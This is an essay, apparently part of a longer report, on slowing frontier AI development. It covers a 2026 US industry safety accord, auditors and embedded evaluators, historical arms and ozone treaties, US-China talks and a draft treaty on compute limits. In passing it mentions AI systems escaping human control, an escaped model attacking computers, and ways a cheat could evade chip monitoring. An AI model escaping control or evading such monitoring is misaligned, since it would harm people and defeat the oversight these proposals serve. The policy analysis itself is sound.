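On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed an accord on AI safety. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, set up an internal team to check this monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

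The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed to the following schedule, which Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
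| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors, which would check whether the company is keeping the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The signers acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might make sense later.

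A company that hires its own auditor may get a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to pay for pollution audits. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The White House could copy this arrangement by assigning the auditors itself.

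None of the accord's published terms limits how fast companies improve their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor's finding could still delay a model if a company decided to fix the problem before release. The accord is less vulnerable to antitrust suits because it sets no such limit and each company promises to control only its own models. But the signers agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and if they discussed the timing of new models at those meetings, the president's signature would not protect them from antitrust law.

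### Evaluators inside the company

In his September plan, Amodei proposes closer checking than periodic audits. Outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each frontier developer with much the same access as employees. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would give evaluators this access permanently.

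Embedded evaluators could also reduce the legal risk of companies checking one another. Rivals that swapped training plans directly would learn about each other's future products, and antitrust authorities might suspect them of coordinating on more than safety. An evaluator could instead look at every company's plans and tell the companies only whether each had kept its promise, though the promise itself would still need to be legal.

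Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. In the US, these examiners can legally demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. An AI evaluator invited by a company has only the access the company grants and can usually only report a problem or leave. Anthropic has shown METR sensitive evidence and then kept much of it out of the published assessment.

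Examiners with full legal powers can also miss a lot. About 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. People who spend years inside a company may start to see its problems as its managers do. A government could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators among companies, though each new team would need time to learn how the company trains its models.

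### Insuring one another

Another proposal would have AI developers own an insurance company together. Members of this mutual insurer would pay premiums into a common fund that covers damage caused by any member's AI. Each developer would then lose money when a rival had an accident, so it would have a reason to care about the rival's safety.

Suppose four developers share all losses equally, and an accident would cost $40 billion. One of them rushes a model into use, which raises the yearly chance of an accident by 2 percentage points and earns it an extra $500 million a year. The added risk has an expected cost of $800 million a year, but that developer bears only a quarter of it, or $200 million, so it still gains from rushing. If an insurer instead raised that developer's premium by the full $800 million a year, the developer would lose $300 million a year by rushing.

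The insurer would therefore have to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more. American nuclear utilities do something similar. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer they own considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as a model for requiring frontier AI developers to carry insurance.

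Nuclear insurers can estimate risks from decades of operating records, while AI insurers would have only a few serious incidents to learn from. No fund could pay for the worst disasters, so premiums would reflect only smaller accidents unless a government added a charge for the larger ones. Members could also use high premiums to hold back a competitor. American insurers are partly exempt from antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, and a court might call it a boycott if the insurer refused to cover anyone who trained models beyond an agreed limit.

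### Would a slowdown protect the leaders' profits?

Critics of pacing suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading firms and their profits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to make their own agreements (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

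The history of safety standards gives them reason to worry. In 1980 a plastic pipe for electrical wiring threatened the makers of steel pipe. An American fire-safety association was about to decide whether its model building code would allow plastic. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel makers.

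The cigarette ban suggests that a rule can raise an industry's profits even when its supporters want to protect the public. For AI, the commercial benefit is less clear, because a slowdown could reduce the leaders' growth and let companies it did not bind catch up. The leaders would gain most from a slowdown that kept newcomers out, so any agreement's rules on entry need the most outside scrutiny.

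Supporters of coordination can respond by proposing safeguards. An exemption could cover only named safety measures, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and expire unless Congress renewed it. Developers far behind the frontier could remain free to catch up until their models became dangerous. The government could sit in on the talks and publish a record, though it would have to withhold details that might help attackers. Supervised cooperation has some precedent. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the covid pandemic with some protection from antitrust suits.

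Regulators could also watch prices, which should keep falling during a slowdown, though perhaps more slowly than before. If prices stopped falling soon after the agreement, customers would have good reason to suspect a cartel.

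## Can rival states agree to slow down?

Rival states have agreed to limit weapons and dangerous products several times, and some of those limits held for a decade or more. No higher authority enforces these agreements, so each state has to check on the others and respond if they cheat. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to slow AI development.

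### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that none of them could easily afford. When they met in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by naming the ships each navy should scrap, including many that his own country was still building. In February 1922, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battle cruisers.

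| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

With a few exceptions, the five countries also promised not to start building any new ships of this kind for ten years. This was much like the holiday that Churchill had failed to get from Germany. The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in one of a few well-known shipyards.

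Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages and knew it would accept the lower figure. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer close to home.

The rivalry then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the navies began building cruisers of the largest size allowed. A 1927 conference failed to cap the number because Britain and the United States could not agree. A treaty signed in London in 1930 set cruiser totals for the three largest navies and extended the pause in battleship building to 1936. Japan and Italy built some cruisers well over the weight limit, and foreign observers had no way to weigh them.

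Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio of warships that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed their country. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens that hid the hull. The holiday on building battleships ended after about 15 years because Japan no longer accepted its rank, a problem that better inspections would not have fixed.

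### Missile launchers, 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together called SALT I. One limited defenses against missiles. The other was a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers, which were silos on land and tubes in submarines. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and up to 710 at sea, while the Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 and 950. Each side would count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to hide them.

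A satellite can see a silo but not how many warheads the missile inside it carries. The United States had already begun fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. By 1975 it had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles on land with ones that carried three, which changed its total from 1,054 warheads to

550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154.

The number of warheads on land had doubled without any new launchers. At sea, the United States put missiles on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each. Each missile typically carried ten warheads, for a total of nearly 5,000.

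The negotiators had discussed banning multiple warheads. The Americans, who were ahead, offered a ban only with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered to ban production but not testing, which would have let them catch up on the technology. Neither accepted the other's terms. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had multiple warheads too, on larger missiles that could carry more of them, and American silos were in greater danger.

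A limit on AI chips could fail in the same way, because better algorithms can make each chip more useful, as extra warheads made each missile more destructive. The next agreement, SALT II, partly solved the warhead problem. Each side could watch the other's test flights but could not see inside its missiles, so the agreement counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. An AI agreement could similarly assume that every chip runs the best known algorithm and lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, but this would work only for algorithms the inspectors knew about.

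### Ozone, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. Later amendments tightened the limits, and by 1996 rich countries had almost completely stopped making these CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

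Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later could not sell to them either. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals. Suppose staying out saves a country $50 million a year but costs it $1 million in lost trade for every country that has joined. Staying out is cheaper while there are fewer than 50 members, and joining is cheaper once there are more. Each country that gave up CFCs made it more expensive for the others to keep using them, just as each company that adopts a technology on a treadmill makes it more expensive for the others to hold back. To make sure that members made up enough of the market from the start, the drafters required them to represent two thirds of world consumption before the treaty took effect.

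Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and from 1991 a fund paid their added costs. It has since spent more than $4 billion. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the existing members had agreed to create the fund.

The chemical companies could also make money from substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them and went on to sell replacements. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them as well.

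The ozone problem was easier than a treadmill in one way, because the United States had no reason to fear being the only country to hold back. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

Scientists could also detect cheating from far away by sampling the air, a method that cannot detect AI training. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. In 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

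### How AI compares

| Condition | Battleships | Missiles | CFCs | AI in the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Five navies | Two countries | Many countries, but few large producers | Two leading countries, with others further behind |
| Something countable | Ships and tonnage | Launchers, but not warheads | Tons of chemicals | Chips, but not algorithms |
| Verification | Shipyards in plain view | Satellites | Trade records and air samples | Inspectors inside data centers |
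| Penalty for staying out | Rivals resume building | The rival resumes building | Loss of trade | Loss of access to chips |
| Tolerable alternative | Cruisers | More warheads per missile | Replacement chemicals | Selling and using existing models |

The two arms agreements were easier to accept because each left a loophole. Navies could accept fewer battleships partly because they could still build cruisers, and the Pentagon could accept a freeze on launchers because it could still add warheads. An AI agreement without such a loophole would slow development more, but it would be harder to get states to sign it.

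### Are the two countries racing?

American politicians often say that the country must beat China to advanced AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that this competition has no finish line and that a lead brings only temporary rewards, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. Western countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend more on factories and practical skill than on ideas.

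The treadmill view can be applied to countries, but it would be wrong if recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow by itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because returns usually diminish and progress would run into shortages of hardware and electricity. A state planning for its own survival might not want to rely on their being right.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little sign in China's public statements or actions that its government is trying to win a race to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organizations linked to the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to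 China.

Chinese companies also release many of their best models for anyone to download, which a government seeking a decisive military advantage would be unlikely to allow. But public behavior is weak evidence about secret programs. Even if their government is not racing anyone, Chinese developers can be on a commercial treadmill because they compete with one another and with American companies for customers. A government that wanted a slowdown would still have to restrain them.

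Both groups of critics warn that talk of a race can start one. If American leaders announce that they intend to dominate AI, Chinese leaders have more reason to speed up, and Americans can then point to China's speed as proof that they were right.

### Does racing serve a country's own interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) respond to the case for racing by considering only what benefits the country that races. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change two of the payoffs.

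| Result for one country | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting that a lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both states race, the expected payoff falls because haste makes several disasters more likely. Developers could lose control of an AI system, a small group could use one to seize power, or a country that feared falling behind could attack first. Safety research would suffer too. Tests showing that a model is dangerous are of little use to a country that will not stop, and if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

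Racing alone is less attractive because a lead may not let one country dominate the other. A rival a few months behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense of strict dominance. In the last column, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but better by racing if its rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race, unless its own choice affected what the rival did.

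They think that it would, and the table shows by how much it must. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races if this country races, and *q* the chance that the rival races if this country holds back. The expected payoffs are

racing: 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*

holding back: 3(1 − *q*).

Holding back is better for the United States if it reduces the probability that China races by more than a third. For example, if China would race with a probability of 90% against a racing United States, American restraint would have to bring that below 60%. According to the paper, only the order of the payoffs means much, so these percentages are illustrative.

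Verification makes the requirement easier to meet. A country that quickly discovers its rival racing can resume racing itself, so its payoff in that case might be 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint would then need to reduce the rival's chance of racing by only a fifth instead of a third.

Rivals could also try to stop each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that each country sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but would be unstable. If companies secured their data centers against hackers and spies, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what a data center was doing could start a war. Sabotage also can't destroy a better algorithm that researchers already know.

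### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, but Washington did not immediately issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Researchers at Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But that summer, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported.

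In September, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI." Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

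Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the November meeting that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these methods would be useful even if neither country slowed down. Rendall and his co-authors point out that no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI system. They also note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

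The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement to set up basic guardrails, but said Washington had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

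Xi's position is more open to joint rules than Trump's, but it does not include slowing development. A country can keep humans in control of its weapons and coordinate on safety while training new models as fast as it can. A country that is behind also has more to gain from rules that restrain the country in the lead.

A quick warning through the incident channel might, for example, keep Beijing from treating an attack on Chinese computers by an escaped American model as an act of war. But officials have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Each government also has a reason to stay silent, because reporting an accident reveals what its models can do. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the SALT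 I arms control agreements nine years later.

### Negotiate first or pause first?

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." He welcomed the incident channel, but most of his November plan concerns American law. The controls are meant to preserve the American lead, which would let American companies slow down somewhat without being overtaken.

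American controls on chip exports give China little reason to join an agreement to slow down, because joining wouldn't currently gain it free access to the chips. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join because members were exempt from them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests an arrangement closer to that treaty, in which members would restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members and help other members manage their AI systems. American officials would object that if chips were sold to a member, its army could still use them. Selling them only to data centers open to inspection would reduce that danger.

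Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on a domestic slowdown. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

But a pause would use up the American lead while diplomats talked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The Washington conference took three months, but the final negotiations over ozone took about nine, and SALT I took two and a half years.

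Lifland's fallback of resuming slowly if the talks fail would limit the loss. But American officials would find it hard to judge whether the Chinese government was refusing to stop or just bargaining slowly, and companies would be pressing them to allow a restart.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the full text of an agreement. It would stop progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but people could still use existing models and develop specialized AI such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues think a deal between those two alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

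The treaty would limit the number of operations used to train a model.

| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have banned it.

To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside those facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were serving users or training new models. They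 would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

A rough calculation shows why the inspectors would track chips instead of searching for suspicious buildings. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power use |
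|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A secret project of the larger size would use as much electricity as a town, and a foreign intelligence agency would have a good chance of noticing it. The smaller one would use about as much as a large supermarket. A cheat could also divide the smaller project among 18 groups of 16 chips, each small enough to escape monitoring, although training across distant sites is slower.

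The limit of 16 chips would soon become too loose if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. At the sixfold yearly rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about a year and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

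They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI models more capable, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough to keep track of. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. But a researcher can test an idea on a small computer and keep the result secret, and AI systems that can do research would make the number of skilled people matter less.

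Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up benefits from better AI and the American lead, and would create powers that governments could abuse. They consider these drawbacks less serious than even a 10% chance of human extinction. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower, or that a few years of safety work would remove most of it, would have reason to prefer a shorter and less intrusive agreement. They concede that their proposed agreement does not yet have political support, and suggest starting with openness and trust-building measures. The incident channel could be an early example.

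### Letting a rival inside

Satellites let the superpowers verify SALT I without admitting each other's inspectors. Verifying an AI agreement would require much closer access. Anthropic already withholds some evidence from other developers and would be far more reluctant to show it to Chinese officials.

The inspections would also be unequal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China demands proof that the Americans are slowing down. Most of the monitoring would take place in the United States. In return for accepting a slower pace, China might receive older American models or a share of the economic gains, much as poorer countries received money for giving up CFCs.

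Inspectors could limit their reports to whether a data center had followed the rules, but both governments would have to trust the equipment used to check. Each would also want to keep spying on the other, because inspectors can check only the sites that a country has declared or that someone else has found.

### Models that anyone can download

A ban would come too late for an open-weight model that had already been released, because anyone can copy it. Old refrigerators also kept leaking CFCs for years after factories stopped making the chemicals, but the remaining supply could only shrink.

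Open weights also weaken limits on training, because a developer can add skills to a strong downloaded model with far fewer operations than it would need to train one from scratch. A treaty could also count the operations used to train the original model. The draft treaty's chip monitoring would catch large projects that build on downloaded models but miss many small ones.

If a published model could do serious harm simply by running, inspectors would have to control how people used chips as well as how they trained models. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that this would take much more intrusive monitoring, as would AI that could do much of the work of AI research. They therefore wanted an agreement before such models existed. A year later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, so there may be little time left for a simpler treaty.

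The two governments could start with a partial agreement to test open-weight models before release and block those above an agreed level of danger. Compliance would be easy to check, since released models are public. But Chinese companies use open models to win users abroad, so they would give up more than American companies that mostly sell access to closed ones. The rule also would not affect models that either country kept secret.

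### Who would accept second place?

A freeze at today's levels would keep the United States ahead, so China has reason to reject it. A common ceiling somewhat above today's best models would let China catch up while American companies waited, which gives American leaders who see their lead as protection a reason to refuse.

The Washington treaty settled a similar dispute with fixed ratios, and Japan's resentment of its share helped destroy the treaty. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, which the Americans could accept because they had more warheads. Even so, Congress asked that any future treaty set equal limits for both countries.

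Rival states have no agreed way to compare their AI capabilities. A navy could count its rival's ships, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each country may therefore reach a different conclusion about who is ahead, which makes it harder to agree on equal terms. The uncertainty could also help a little, because two governments that each believe they are slightly ahead might both be willing to stop.
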